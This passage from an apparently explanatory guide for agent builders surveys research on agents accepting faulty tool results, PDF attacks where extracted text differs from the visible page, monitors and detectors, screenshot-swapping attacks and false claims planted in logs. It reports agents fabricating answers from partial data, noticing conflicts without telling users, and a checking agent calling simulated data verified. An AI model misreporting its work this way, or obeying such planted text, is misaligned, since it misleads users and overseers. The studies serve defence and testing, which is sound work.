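A builder can check whether a summary loses rules by repeating Chen's experiment, which involves stating a rule, forcing a compaction and then making a request that breaks the rule. If the agent carries out the request, the builder can add the rule to the same summary and repeat the request. A refusal this time suggests that the agent broke the rule because the summary had left it out. If the agent breaks the rule again, that suggests it doesn't reliably follow the rule even when it can see it. The initial test, without the rule added back, also works when the builder can't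 read the summary, as with the encrypted summaries in a harness such as Codex, or when the summary goes to a different agent.

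## Following a wrong tool result to the conclusion

A wrong tool result changes an agent's conclusion only if the agent accepts it and carries it through the steps that follow. To study this acceptance, researchers use fault injection. They run an agent on a task, alter one tool result before the model reads it, and compare the outcome with a run in which the tool worked. Because agents vary from run to run, the studies below use hundreds or thousands of runs.

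### How often agents accept a wrong result

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models with a web search, a second language model that summarised documents, and a code executor that did arithmetic. For the searches, another model rewrote the results so that a false answer fitted the surrounding text. For a question about the German chancellor, the false answer could be plausible (Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor), invented (Teslan Fengrave) or unrelated (the number 11).

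The adoption rate is the share of runs with a false tool result in which the false content reached the final answer. The override rate is the same share, counting only questions that the model answers correctly without the tool. The table gives average percentages for plausible false content.

| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7 | 68.0 | 56.4 |
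| Summarising model | 28.8 | 40.1 | 26.8 |
| Code executor | 85.3 | 35.5 | 33.5 |

Builders give agents a search tool to fill gaps in the model's knowledge, so high adoption of search results is not a fault in itself. The override rate is a better guide, though overriding can be reasonable when the model's knowledge may be out of date. That reason does not apply to facts that never change, yet the override rate for those was still above half. All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several answered "Albert II" after reading altered search results.

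Agents were more cautious when the tool's answer made no sense, but they still adopted invented names and values in 36.9% of runs and unrelated answers in 12.6%. Four stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, adopted about half of the plausible false answers on a subset of the questions.

Whether an agent adopts a wrong result can also depend on how the result arrives. In a test with six models, agents adopted 40.2% of wrong arithmetic results from the code executor, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same numbers. The two conditions also differed in whether the model could call tools, so the source of the number may not explain the whole gap. Still, a builder who tests an agent by pasting wrong values into its prompt could greatly underestimate how often it adopts wrong tool results.

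Agents often notice a problem and don't tell the user. When they adopted false content from the search tool or the code executor, they warned the user in 4.2% of answers. Two Qwen models, whose full reasoning is available, mentioned a conflict in that reasoning in 88% and 96% of the runs where they adopted a wrong arithmetic result. In more than 60% of those runs, they had written down the correct value.

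### Instructions, labels and training

Yang and colleagues also tried to make models adopt wrong results less often. Telling six models to compare search results with their own knowledge lowered average adoption of wrong results from 75.4% to 67.6%, but accuracy with correct search results fell from 94.2% to 90.9%. Telling them to verify conflicting results with further tool calls lowered adoption only to 70.0%, but did not reduce accuracy. This second instruction also lowered adoption of wrong arithmetic from 40.2% to 30.4%.

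Labelling search results as low-reliability reduced adoption to 70.3%, compared with 74.9% for a high-reliability label. Such labels are useful only if the search provider can tell which results are unreliable. Further training did little. The largest drop in adoption was 4.7 percentage points, for a model that also lost 1.7 points of accuracy when the results were correct.

The researchers also found that a simple classifier could use the internal activations of three models to tell wrong arithmetic results from correct ones almost perfectly. Half of the wrong results had the wrong sign, which may have made them easier to recognise. Shifting the activations in the direction linked with wrong results generally made the models less likely to adopt them, but it clearly improved accuracy in only one model. Too strong a shift made all three less accurate, even when the tool was right.

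### Announced and silent faults

A timeout or a missing tool normally produces an error message, but a silent fault does not. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared the two kinds of fault in 1,920 trials with six models on tasks such as booking travel and managing files. In the silent trials, the tool returned, for example, a number that was off by 20% to 60% or a list with one item missing.

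Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message, 58.8% of trials with a silent fault, and 26.8% of trials with no fault. If agents raise false alarms at the 26.8% rate whatever the tool returns, they detected only about 44% of the silent faults.

In a test of two related models, prompting the agent to check each result did not improve its detection of silent faults. The detection rate was 60.6% without the added line and 59.6% with it. Yang and colleagues' verification instruction may have worked better because it told the agent what to do about a conflict.

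With silent faults, agents left the environment in the same state as a fault-free run in 60.4% of trials. Two fault-free runs of the same task matched only 63.3% of the time, so the faults seemed to do little damage by this measure. But the measure covers only what the agent changed, and it misses errors in what the agent told the user, such as a wrong account balance that it read and reported.

### Partial data and a monitor

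Incomplete results are especially easy to accept. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) ran four agents on 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and injected nine types of fault. They classed each of 2,100 answers as correct, an honest failure, or fabricated. An answer counted as fabricated if it was specific, wrong and presented as fact, even if the agent had calculated it properly from bad data. In one run, a truncated read returned only half of the rows, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750.

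Agents fabricated answers in 17.3% of all runs and in 38.3% of runs with truncated data. When the system denied permission to read a file, they fabricated answers in 15.3% of runs and reported the failure in 78.1%. To test whether the content of the result caused this difference, the researchers altered the same tool call in three ways. The fabrication rate was 35.2% with partial data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with a refusal.

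In 91% of the runs with truncated or malformed data, the agent repeated the faulty call at most once, so retrying was not the cause. The researchers call this behavior silent ingestion, meaning that the agent accepts the bad data when it first receives it and bases its answer on it.

Their remedy is a monitor that combines a second, stronger model with checks written in code. After an error message appears, the model reviews each further step and can tell the agent to change course, for example to stop repeating a call that will never work. When the agent submits an answer, the code recalculates simple totals, counts and averages from the rows the agent retrieved, and looks for the answer's main values in the tool outputs. If the answer contains nothing to check, the agent must restate it. Finally, the model checks that the answer addresses the original question. The agent can revise a rejected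 answer once.

The code checks replaced an earlier design in which a model judged whether an answer was fabricated. Of that design's 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones.

The monitor raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. It helped much less with truncated data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. A truncated result carries no error message, so the monitor never acted in 224 of 324 such runs. The code checks can't help either, because a total calculated from half the rows is consistent with the half the agent received. The data processing inequality implies that a monitor that reads only what the agent sees cannot restore the missing rows. It would need other information, such as a separate count of the rows in the file.

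The agents fabricated more when they had to act without written reasoning, with the rate rising from 17.3% to 25.6%. Yang and colleagues likewise found that thinking lowered the adoption of plausible errors in the two Qwen models they compared. In Kraishan's study, by contrast, reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than similar models without extended reasoning. However, Kraishan counted a fault as noticed only if the agent mentioned it, so reasoning models may have noticed some faults without mentioning them.

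### Whether stronger models defer more

In *When the Tool Decides* (2026), Wang and Vemuri tested how far agents defer to a tool when assigning research papers to subjects. The tool was a graph neural network, a model that classifies an item partly by the items it is linked to. Agreement with the tool rose from 60% for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters to 98% for one with 7 billion. The tool also offered a score indicating when its answer was likely to be wrong, but in 83% of cases the 7-billion-parameter agent called the tool once and never looked at the score.

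This deference was mostly sensible. Without the tool, the larger model classified between 16% and 42% of papers correctly, depending on how similar the linked papers were, while the tool managed 30% to 71%. Two models from other families, Mistral and OLMo, agreed with the tool on only 53% and 60% of papers, which made them less accurate than the tool. But the agent did not recognise when the tool was wrong. Wang and Vemuri calculated that always making the best choice between the tool, a lookup of linked papers and the model's own judgement would have added 12 to 22 percentage points to accuracy.

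The trend with size also has a simpler explanation than growing trust, since the smallest of these models may have been poor at using any tool result. These models were all small, though, and when Yang and colleagues tested a wider range, they found that larger models generally adopted fewer wrong results, although not with every tool.

### A correct answer to the wrong request

A tool that works properly can also mislead the agent if the request is wrong. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) changed one detail of an agent's first tool call after the model had written it. In one weather query, London was replaced with Manchester, so the tool returned accurate weather for the wrong city.

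Across 1,085 pairs of runs, this change raised the share of wrong answers from 52.4% to 74.5%. Some agents rarely made a valid call, so there was often nothing to alter. In the 376 pairs where the altered run made at least one call and no call failed, the share of wrong answers rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. In more than half of the cases where the change turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the agent never repeated the call with the right detail.

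Scoring by a panel of language models nearly hid this effect, putting the increase for the same answers at 2.5 percentage points. The judges could not tell whether a temperature was right because they had only a description of each task to compare with, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai". Builders running this kind of test therefore need to compare the answers with the values that the correct tool call returns.

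### From the first error to the failure

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. The error typically entered 18% of the way through the run. Agents then reused the false information at a median of five points before the run failed.

In 68 of the runs, a message or tool result contradicted the error before the failure. Agents acted on this evidence in only 7 of those runs. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. In one case, a checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

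The researchers describe another run, in a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. The agent changed its own account name to "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply, although evidence that it had asked the wrong person appeared twice.

An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs, but no response fully removed the error. The usual response was a new plan based on the same false belief as the old one. This is weak evidence of how often agents recover in general, because the sample contained only failures, and a run in which an agent fixed its error would probably have succeeded. Another limitation is that a language model did all the annotation.

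Few of these errors were tool faults. Eight began in a tool's interface or the outside environment, and ten occurred when an agent misread or ignored information it had received. Most of the others were bad decisions or invented facts by the agents. The ten errors from misreading or ignoring information led to failure after a median of 8.5 steps, compared with 5 for invented facts.

### Why late checks fail

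In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) followed wrong numbers through a chain of four agents that wrote financial reports. The first agent extracted figures from company filings, the second calculated changes and ratios, the third wrote the report and the fourth reviewed it. Each later agent saw only the previous agent's text. The researchers inserted 346 wrong figures after the first step.

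Suppose the first agent passes on a cost of $71.2 billion when the filing gives $63.1 billion. The second agent calculates an increase of 8.3% from the wrong figure. The third writes that costs rose because of supply problems, and the fourth finds the reasoning sound. To find the error, a checker would then have to trace the sentence about supply problems back to the wrong cost figure.

Without the filings, GPT-4o detected 72.0% of the errors in the first agent's text and 50.9% in the final report. A program that compared the numbers with reference values detected 91.9% in the first agent's text and 67.1% in the final report. Most of the drop in the program's detection rate came when the second agent turned the figures into changes and ratios.

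In a separate experiment, 60.7% of the errors survived to the final report with no check, 58.4% with one check at the end, and 16.2% with a check after every agent. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. The experiment does not establish this, because the check at the end could only report errors. No agent came after it to correct them, so it could not have reduced survival.

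The checks between agents also had access to reference values, which a real system would usually lack. The last check caught only 10.7% of errors, but earlier checks had already removed many of the easy ones. The fall in detection from one agent's text to the next is better evidence for checking early, which means comparing a figure with its source while the figure is still in the form the tool returned.

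Catching an error did not always repair the report. In 87 of 266 interventions, the wrong figure disappeared but the correct one did not replace it.

### What compounding predicts

A simple calculation gives a first estimate of the risk in a long chain. If each step is right with probability *p* and errors are independent, the probability that all *t* steps are right is *p*<sup>t</sup>. For ten steps that are each 95% faithful,

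0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.60

so 60% of runs remain intact. Keeping 90% of ten-step runs intact would require each step to be right about 99% of the time.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) states the assumptions behind this formula: every step has the same accuracy, errors are independent, and the agent never corrects a mistake. Independence means that step seven is as likely to be right after a wrong step six as after a correct one. This assumption fails when an agent builds on a wrong result from step six, because even careful work at step seven then gives a wrong result.

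Shared sources are a separate problem, because ten queries to the same badly parsed log may all be wrong for the same reason. The table compares three idealised cases.

| How errors arise over ten steps | Runs with no wrong result | Average wrong results in the other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Each step has its own 5% chance of error | 60% | 1.2 |
| The same, but each step builds on the last and never corrects it | 60% | 5.9 |
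| All steps rely on one source with a 5% chance of being wrong | 95% | 10 |

When the steps share a source, the formula overstates the chance that something goes wrong but badly understates how many steps go wrong at once. Comparing the steps is also useless, because all ten agree. A majority vote among three independent readings, each 95% reliable, is right 99.3% of the time, but a vote among three readings of one faulty source is no better than a single reading.

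Correcting errors also has a large effect. If each step in the second case had a 20% chance of repairing an existing error, the result at step ten would be right in 81% of runs, compared with 60% without repair. The studies of acceptance suggest that agents often fail to correct silent faults, though the rate must depend on the task and on what else the agent can see.

Accuracy can also change during a run. Sinha and colleagues had models look up numbers and keep a running total, and planted errors in the record of earlier turns. The more errors there were in a model's past answers, the more often it made new ones, and using a larger model did not reduce this effect. Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided the problem. The task also makes a difference. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models that only had to add one to a counter at each step stayed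 accurate, unlike the models that kept a running total.

### A theorem about accumulated distortion

Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, offer a more optimistic model. They score each response from 0 to 1 for how far it departs from the correct facts, and add the scores. If Δ<sub>t</sub> is the distortion at step *t*, the total after *T* steps is

*D*(*T*) = Δ<sub>1</sub> + Δ<sub>2</sub> + … + Δ<sub>T</sub>

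They then track the expected final total as each new response arrives. These expectations form a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value equals its current value. If no single response can change the expectation much, a standard inequality limits how far the final total can be from its average.

The limit rests on three assumptions:

- The influence of a response fades by a constant factor β at each step.
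- One response directly affects at most *B* later queries, and β*B* is less than 1.
- A small change in the input causes only a small change in the response, with a strength α of at most 1.

With *C* = α/(1 − β*B*), the theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − η,

*D*(*T*) − E[*D*(*T*)] ≤ (1 + *C*) √(2*T* ln(1/η))

where E[*D*(*T*)] is the average total. Fan and colleagues describe the result as linear growth that rules out exponential failure. The linear part follows from the scoring, since *T* scores of at most 1 cannot add up to more than *T*, whatever the agent does. In their experiments, the total grew by about 0.5 per step in chains of up to 60 steps.

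The theorem's own contribution is the limit on deviations from the average, which is loose for short chains. At 95% confidence and ten steps, this limit is at least 7.7, even if responses don't influence each other. The average total was about 5 and the maximum is 10, so the theorem excludes no possible total. With an average of 0.5 per step, it excludes some totals only after about 24 steps, or later if responses do influence each other.

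The assumptions also fit ordinary agents poorly. In the usual agent loop, every tool result stays in the prompt, so one result can directly affect all later queries. With β at 0.7, the value in the main experiment, the second condition fails as soon as one result affects two queries. The experiments satisfied it because the researchers built chains in which each query followed from the previous response with probability β. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the tools always returned the same stored answers.

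It is also doubtful that the influence of a false tool result fades. In 74 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, agents retained the false information and used it again. Gurram's test, which altered a single detail, showed that small changes don't always have small effects.

The distortion score can also miss errors that matter. It combines matching of facts with similarity of meaning, and the researchers cut it by 80% without changing the responses, by putting all the weight on similarity. An invoice total with one wrong digit would probably score as very similar to the correct one.

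Fan and colleagues recommend re-grounding, or checking against an authoritative source, about every nine steps. The interval is the number of steps it takes for influence to fall below 5%:

ln 0.05 / ln 0.7 ≈ 8.4, rounded up to 9

By this reasoning, the agent rechecks when an old error has already faded. The formula also gives a longer interval when errors last longer, such as 29 steps when β is 0.9. The figure of nine is therefore a poor basis for a schedule. The financial reports suggest checking a value before the agent transforms it, however few steps have passed.

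### Measuring how each agent responds

A builder can measure how errors spread instead of assuming that they fade. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, run the same task with and without an injected error and compare what goes into and comes out of each agent. This gives an estimate of how strongly the agent passes the error on. A simplified example with invented figures is a chain whose agents multiply an incoming error by 0.9, 1.2 and 0.5. The second agent makes the error worse, the third corrects half of it, and

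0.9 × 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.54

of the original error reaches the end. The full model handles several types of error at once, and workflows in which agents vote, debate or send work back.

The researchers used these measurements to rank test conditions by how much an injected error would change the final output. The average rank correlation with the measured changes was 0.84 (1 would be a perfect match), compared with 0.47 for a method that predicted the final effect directly. A high score means that the output changes a lot, not necessarily that the answer is likely to be wrong.

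They also used measurements of this kind to choose which agent should receive extra retrieved documents. Accuracy was on average 19 percentage points higher than in the same system without retrieval, and the system used 16% more tokens. Giving the documents to any agent would probably have produced some of that gain.

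## Testing for documents that machines and people read differently

In the fault-injection studies, researchers altered a tool's result. A PDF can mislead an agent even when every tool works as designed, because the file's creator can make the extracted text differ from what a person sees on the page.

### Two readings of one file

A PDF page is a list of drawing instructions. For each character, the file gives a code, a font and a position, and the font supplies the shape to draw. The shape does not identify the letter, so an extractor looks up the code in a separate table that maps codes to letters. The file can also attach replacement text to part of a page, which some extractors return instead of the drawn characters. A viewer needs neither the table nor the replacement text to draw the page.

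The table lets people search and copy text in fonts with unusual character numbering, and the replacement text helps screen readers. Scanned documents often carry an invisible layer of OCR text that makes them searchable. According to Liu and Ming, the services that feed PDFs to language models do no more than the PDF standard does to make the two readings agree.

Markwood, Shen and colleagues exploited this mismatch in *PDF Mirage* (2017), before people routinely gave PDFs to language models. They targeted online services that copied the text out of a PDF because running OCR on every page cost too much. In a reconstruction of one conference's reviewer-assignment system, an author could steer a paper to a chosen reviewer by changing the words the system extracted. A student could also hand in a copied essay from which the plagiarism checker Turnitin would extract mostly gibberish. The researchers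 aimed for a similarity score of 5% to 15%, since zero would look unnatural.

Markwood and colleagues also submitted five well-known papers with masked text to four search engines. The attack worked on Bing, Yahoo! and DuckDuckGo, but not on Google.

### Soundness and completeness

Liu and Ming define faithful extraction by comparing two sets of claims. *V*(*D*) is the set of claims a person can see in document *D*, and *X*<sub>e</sub>(*D*) is the set of claims in the text that extractor *e* returns.

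- The extraction is sound if *X*<sub>e</sub>(*D*) contains no material claim that is absent from *V*(*D*) or contradicts it.
- The extraction is complete if *X*<sub>e</sub>(*D*) leaves out nothing in *V*(*D*) whose absence would change the outcome of the task.

A claim is material if adding, removing or contradicting it would change the answer. Suppose a contract has a payment period of 60 days. If the extracted text includes a penalty clause that isn't on any page, the extraction is unsound. If the text omits the payment period, the extraction is incomplete. If the text has 90 days instead of 60, the extraction is both. A missing page number is normally harmless unless the agent has to cite the page.

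### Four kinds of gap

Liu and Ming call a PDF with two conflicting readings a split-view PDF. To find how this can happen, they used a machine-readable model of the PDF format to generate 532 groups of test files. They ran these through several open-source PDF programs and looked for cases where the page stayed the same but the extracted text did not match it. They found 25 distinct gaps, 14 of which had no direct counterpart in earlier work on PDFs and language models.

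| Family | What the extractor returns | Gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic override | Different text that the file declares in place of the visible words | 3 |
| Hidden text | The visible words plus others that the page does not show | 11 |
| Reading order | The visible words in a different order | 3 |
| Font decoding | A guess at the visible words, because font information is missing or ambiguous | 8 |

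Some of these differences also arise by accident. The order of text in a file often reflects how a program generated it, so text from an ordinary two-column page can be extracted in the wrong order. Many academic papers lack the table that maps character codes to letters for some fonts, so the extractor has to guess.

### Tests on extractors and commercial services

The researchers first ran one harmless test file per gap through 16 PDF programs and text-extraction tools. Every gap misled at least one of them. Adobe Acrobat was the most consistent, with 9 gaps, and PDFium the least, with 22.

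They then tested seven commercial services in March 2026 by asking each to summarize a document briefly or answer a question about it. In a typical question, they asked for a review code that appeared in one form on the page and another in the extracted text. The researchers counted a gap as exposed if the model gave the false version in at least one of ten attempts. They did not count summaries that only warned of hidden text. Each service exposed between 12 and 21 of the 25 gaps.

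Most of these results were repeatable. Of the 169 exposed combinations of gap, service and task type, 161 succeeded at least eight times in ten. In 1,260 control runs with the gap removed, no model gave the false version.

The totals do not measure how likely an attack is to succeed, because an attacker needs only one gap that works. A service with 12 gaps may not be much safer than one with 21.

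### Why the ingestion software matters more than the model

Before a model sees a PDF, ingestion software turns the file into text, images or both. The same model can receive different input depending on how the user accesses it. The table shows the number of exposed gaps for five of the models.

| Model | Company's own API | Web chat | Cloud host |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 19 | 17 (Azure) |
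| Grok 4.2 | 17 | 18 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 19 | 15 (Amazon Bedrock) |
| GLM-5.1 | 14 | 14 | not tested |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 0 | not tested |

Changing the model but not the route often made no difference. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 differ considerably in ability, but they exposed the same 15 gaps through Anthropic's API. GPT-5.5 exposed three fewer gaps than GPT-5.4, all among the four that also disappeared when GPT-5.4 ran on Azure. This suggests that the software changed how it handled oddly placed or sized text, not that the model became less likely to accept it.

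Running a model locally did not remove the problem. The desktop applications Ollama and LM Studio passed the misleading text to the model for 16 and 17 gaps, respectively. Both resisted two of the three semantic overrides, but only because their extractors do not support replacement text.

A builder can use harmless test files like these to find out which version of a document's text reaches the model. Liu and Ming distinguished all 16 programs and tools from their output on a single four-page file. For an unknown commercial service, the result indicates what kind of extraction it uses but not the exact software. The test needs repeating because a company can change its ingestion software without renaming the model.

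### When there is no hidden text to filter

An obvious defence is to delete text that a person could not see. OpenDataLoader, an extractor that advertises such filters, blocked 3 of the 11 hidden-text gaps. Kimi K2.6's service mostly removed whole hidden paragraphs but often missed hidden characters when only a few were added to a visible line.

Better filters could close more of the hidden-text gaps, but they cannot address the other three families. In those, every relevant word is visible on the page, but the extractor reports the wrong letters or puts them in the wrong order. Deleting invisible text can also do harm, because it would remove the searchable layer of a legitimate scan.

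Once a service has reduced a PDF to plain text, a visible sentence and a hidden one can look identical, so a filter that looks for suspicious wording may be unable to tell whether the user could see a sentence. Murray (2025) points out in *PhantomLint* that a filter that reads only the text will raise false alarms on documents that openly discuss prompt injection.

### Scanning the file's structure

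A static scanner checks a file, before its text is extracted, for features that can make machines and people read it differently. Liu and Ming's scanner takes less than 0.3 seconds per academic paper, while drawing the pages and running OCR on them takes more than 20. It flagged all 25 of their test files, but they had written its rules for the kinds of mismatch in those files, so the result does not show how it would handle a new kind. It missed two of seven samples from another toolkit because they used methods it was not designed to detect.

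The scanner also flags ordinary files. Among 4,722 academic papers, it raised a font-decoding warning for 6.8% and a reading-order warning for 3.1%. The researchers inspected 30 of the font warnings and found no attacks. Warnings about semantic overrides and hidden text each appeared in 0.5% or less of the papers and 0.5% or less of 5,000 PDFs from the web. Liu and Ming recommend using the scanner to choose which files need a closer check, not to block files.

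Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026), in *CrackedPDFs*, trained a detector to look for hidden instructions using both a file's structure and its text. Their benchmark contains 29,322 PDFs generated from 4,983 one-page documents such as memos, invoices and course notes. A third of the PDFs contain a hidden instruction, and the rest are harmless. Many of the harmless files are matched to one with a hidden instruction made from the same document, so a detector cannot succeed just by recognising the layout.

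On 2,919 test files, the detector found 971 of the 973 injected PDFs and wrongly flagged 78 of the 1,946 harmless ones. Its accuracy on the matched pairs implies that nearly all these false alarms were among the matched files. PromptGuard, an existing classifier that read only the extracted text, found 25.2% of the injected files.

This gap does not measure how much the structural evidence contributed, because the combined detector had trained on files from the same generator and PromptGuard had not. Models trained on structure alone had F1 scores of at most 0.651, compared with 0.960 for the combined detector. Training a text-only classifier on the same cleaned text would be a fairer test of what structure adds.

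The benchmark also shows how easily such tests go wrong. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored perfectly, but an audit found that it relied on marker words the generator had put in the injected files. Thienpreecha and Subramanian had removed these markers from the combined detector's input.

They also tested the detector on hiding methods excluded from its training data. It did well on several, but when instructions were hidden as acrostics, it rated the injected file as more suspicious than its harmless match in only 42.4% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Thienpreecha and Subramanian do not claim that the detector would work on real documents or against an attacker who adapts to it.

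### Reading the rendered page

An agent can read an image of each page instead of the text stored in the file. Hidden text, stored letters that differ from those displayed, and a misleading text order then never reach the model. Luo, Zhang and Zhong (2026) tested PDFs with altered fonts on six platforms and found that most of those relying on text extraction were vulnerable, while those using OCR were not. They recommend this approach wherever security matters.

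Reading pages as images exposes the agent to the mistakes that OCR systems and vision-language models make even on pages nobody has tampered with, and it costs more than reading text. According to Anthropic's *PDF support*, a three-page PDF on Amazon Bedrock uses about 1,000 tokens as text and 7,000 as text and images. One of Bedrock's interfaces supplies only the text unless the developer turns on citations.

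Cost may also explain why some services change method on longer files. Liu and Ming found that Gemini's web chat exposed none of the 25 gaps in documents of 1, 40 and 80 pages, but exposed 21 at 120 pages, with the misleading page at the end. The user saw no sign of the change, and a builder who had tested only short files would have concluded that the service was safe.

According to Anthropic's *Upload files to Claude*, the chat application similarly switches from analysing text and visual elements in PDFs of up to 100 pages to analysing only text in those of 101 to 1,000 pages. Splitting a long PDF into parts of 100 pages or fewer should keep the images available. The application extracts only text from Word files, whatever their length.

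A service described as using vision may also give the model the file's text, so the description doesn't establish that the model reads only what a person sees. Google's *Document understanding* describes Gemini as using "native vision" on PDFs of up to 1,000 pages. In the March tests, Gemini 3 still showed 12 gaps between machine and human readings through its API, including 10 of the 11 that involve hidden text.

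### Comparing both readings

The most direct test is to extract the text, read the image separately and compare the two. Giving the model both does not replace this comparison. According to OpenAI's *File inputs*, its API sends vision-capable models both the extracted text and the page images, and Anthropic's API does the same. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still exposed 21 and 15 gaps, respectively. If both services already worked this way in March, the models often accepted the false text without noticing that the image contradicted it.

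PhantomLint compares the extracted text with the visible page as a separate step. It first searches the extracted text for passages that resemble instructions to a language model. It then renders the part of the page where each passage should appear, runs OCR on the image, and reports any suspicious words that the OCR did not find. The method does not depend on how the text was hidden, and it worked on all 26 test files that Murray built with various hiding techniques.

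PhantomLint also found the hidden instructions in all 113 real documents that Murray collected, most of them CVs and research papers. Murray found many of these documents by searching for stock phrases that closely resemble those on the tool's own list, which makes the result less impressive. On 3,257 papers accepted at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, PhantomLint raised three alarms, all false and caused by OCR errors. The organisers had reported hidden instructions in accepted papers, so either their authors had removed the instructions by then or the tool missed them.

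PhantomLint's rate of false alarms is low partly because it checks so little. It would not flag a false payment period, because a number of days does not look like an instruction. It also checks only for extracted words that are missing from the image. This covers only part of soundness, since a passage with its words rearranged would pass, and it does not test completeness.

A full comparison would cover these cases but produce many more differences to sort through. Some would be OCR errors and others legitimate, such as replacement text for screen readers. Liu and Ming propose this kind of consistency check as a longer-term defence and say that each service must decide which differences to allow. A full comparison would also be slow. PhantomLint took an average of 68 seconds per ICML paper on a 2021 laptop, even though it ran OCR only on suspicious passages.

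In 2017, Markwood and colleagues proposed a comparison that takes less computation. Their method draws each distinct character in a document's fonts once and checks that its shape matches the letter stored in the file, so it checks 100 to 2,000 characters instead of the 50,000 to 75,000 in a whole document. It can detect a font that displays a different letter from the one stored, but not hidden text in a normal font.

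An agent can also limit the work by comparing only the names, dates and amounts its answer depends on. If the readings conflict, the page is usually the better guide to what the user saw. Agreement shows only that people and machines receive the same words, not that the words are true.

### When the screen is not what the agent believes

A similar mismatch can affect agents that operate a computer through screenshots. The agent looks at an image of the screen and replies with an action, such as a click at a pair of coordinates. Without the image, the coordinates don't show what is being clicked, so a safeguard that reads only the command cannot tell a harmless click from a dangerous one.

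Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Confused Deputy*, give this failure a formal definition. The model receives a screenshot *s*′ and chooses an action *a* = *f*(*s*′), intending to click the element *e*<sub>perceived</sub>. On the real display, the coordinates belong to *e*<sub>actual</sub>. A visual confused deputy event occurs when

*e*<sub>perceived</sub> ≠ *e*<sub>actual</sub>

The name comes from an older security problem, in which a program with legitimate authority misuses it on someone else's behalf.

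The mismatch can arise because the model misjudges where a button is, compromised software alters the screenshot before the model receives it, or the screen changes between the screenshot and the click. To demonstrate the effect of altered screenshots, the researchers swapped the images of two buttons in a screenshot of a security dashboard, so that an agent trying to acknowledge an alert would have clicked the button for resetting credentials. They tested this by hand, without a language model. When they clicked where the altered screenshot showed the acknowledge button, the reset dialogue opened.

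Liu and colleagues argue that such an attack would look like an ordinary misclick, citing a 2025 benchmark in which 56.7% of actions missed their target. That figure describes earlier systems, and the argument weakens as agents become more accurate. Greater accuracy does not help, however, if the screenshot is false or out of date.

Asking the agent to double-check itself also helps little, because it would judge the click from the same faulty picture. The proposed safeguard therefore runs outside the agent. Before each click, it crops the screenshot around the coordinates and compares the crop with reference images of permitted and restricted buttons. It separately compares the agent's stated reason with examples of safe and dangerous intentions. In the basic version, either comparison can block the click.

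The two checks catch different problems. In 20 scenarios with plain buttons such as "Send", the text check detected all of the dangerous actions and the image check detected none. In a test with 260 screenshots from professional software, a version that relied mainly on images blocked 87.4% of wrong clicks and allowed 88.8% of correct ones. At that rate, if errors were independent, an agent making 20 correct clicks would have at least one blocked about 91% of the time.

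The safeguard mainly judges whether a click looks dangerous, not whether it matches what the agent meant to do, so a click on the wrong button could pass if that button is harmless. In a test of 13 scenarios, it blocked all seven harmful clicks, but only one of those seven involved a mismatch between intention and target. It also blocked two of the six safe clicks. It does not examine typed text or sequences of actions.

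The safeguard is not an independent check if it gets its screenshot from the compromised software, because it then receives the same swapped buttons as the agent. Builders should therefore have it take its own screenshot directly from the display, as close as possible to the moment of the click. Records kept for later investigation also need a screenshot taken this way, because a log containing only the altered one would show the agent clicking the correct button.

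## Testing for false claims inside accurate logs and tool results

Comparing a PDF's text with its displayed page can reveal differences between them, but not a false statement that an outsider wrote and a tool copied exactly. For example, someone can try to log in with a false statement about the system as the username, and if the login fails, the error log may record it.

*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) describes the same problem in cloud storage. Whoever uploads or requests a file chooses its name, and a provider that keeps accurate logs passes that name on to everyone who later reads them. Decoys, fake resources that defenders set up to attract intruders, increase the risk because an intruder who can write to one can expect a defender to read the result.

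### How a false fact justifies a harmful action

In the restaurant example from PIPES, the user wants mild rice noodles from the highest-rated restaurant. The platform rates Honest Bowl at 4.5 and Attacker Noodles, which writes its own tags, at 3.9.

A guard that reviews each action can block an order that the agent places because of a command in the tags. State corruption is harder to catch. If the tags instead falsely claim a platform rating of 4.9, the guard approves the order because the restaurant appears to be the highest rated.

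Kariyappa and colleagues call the underlying weakness the agent perception gap. Tool responses rarely show where their contents came from or what kind of information each part should contain. People learn this by using websites, but an agent may be seeing a tool's output format for the first time. In this example, the tag would be suspect even if the rating were correct, because a merchant has no authority to set the platform's ratings.

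### How outsiders' text reaches an operations agent

Companies also use agents to run IT systems, a practice called AIOps. An alert usually starts the agent, which reads telemetry (the logs, metrics and traces that a running system records about itself) and then proposes a cause and a repair. A person may carry out the repair, or another agent may do so automatically.

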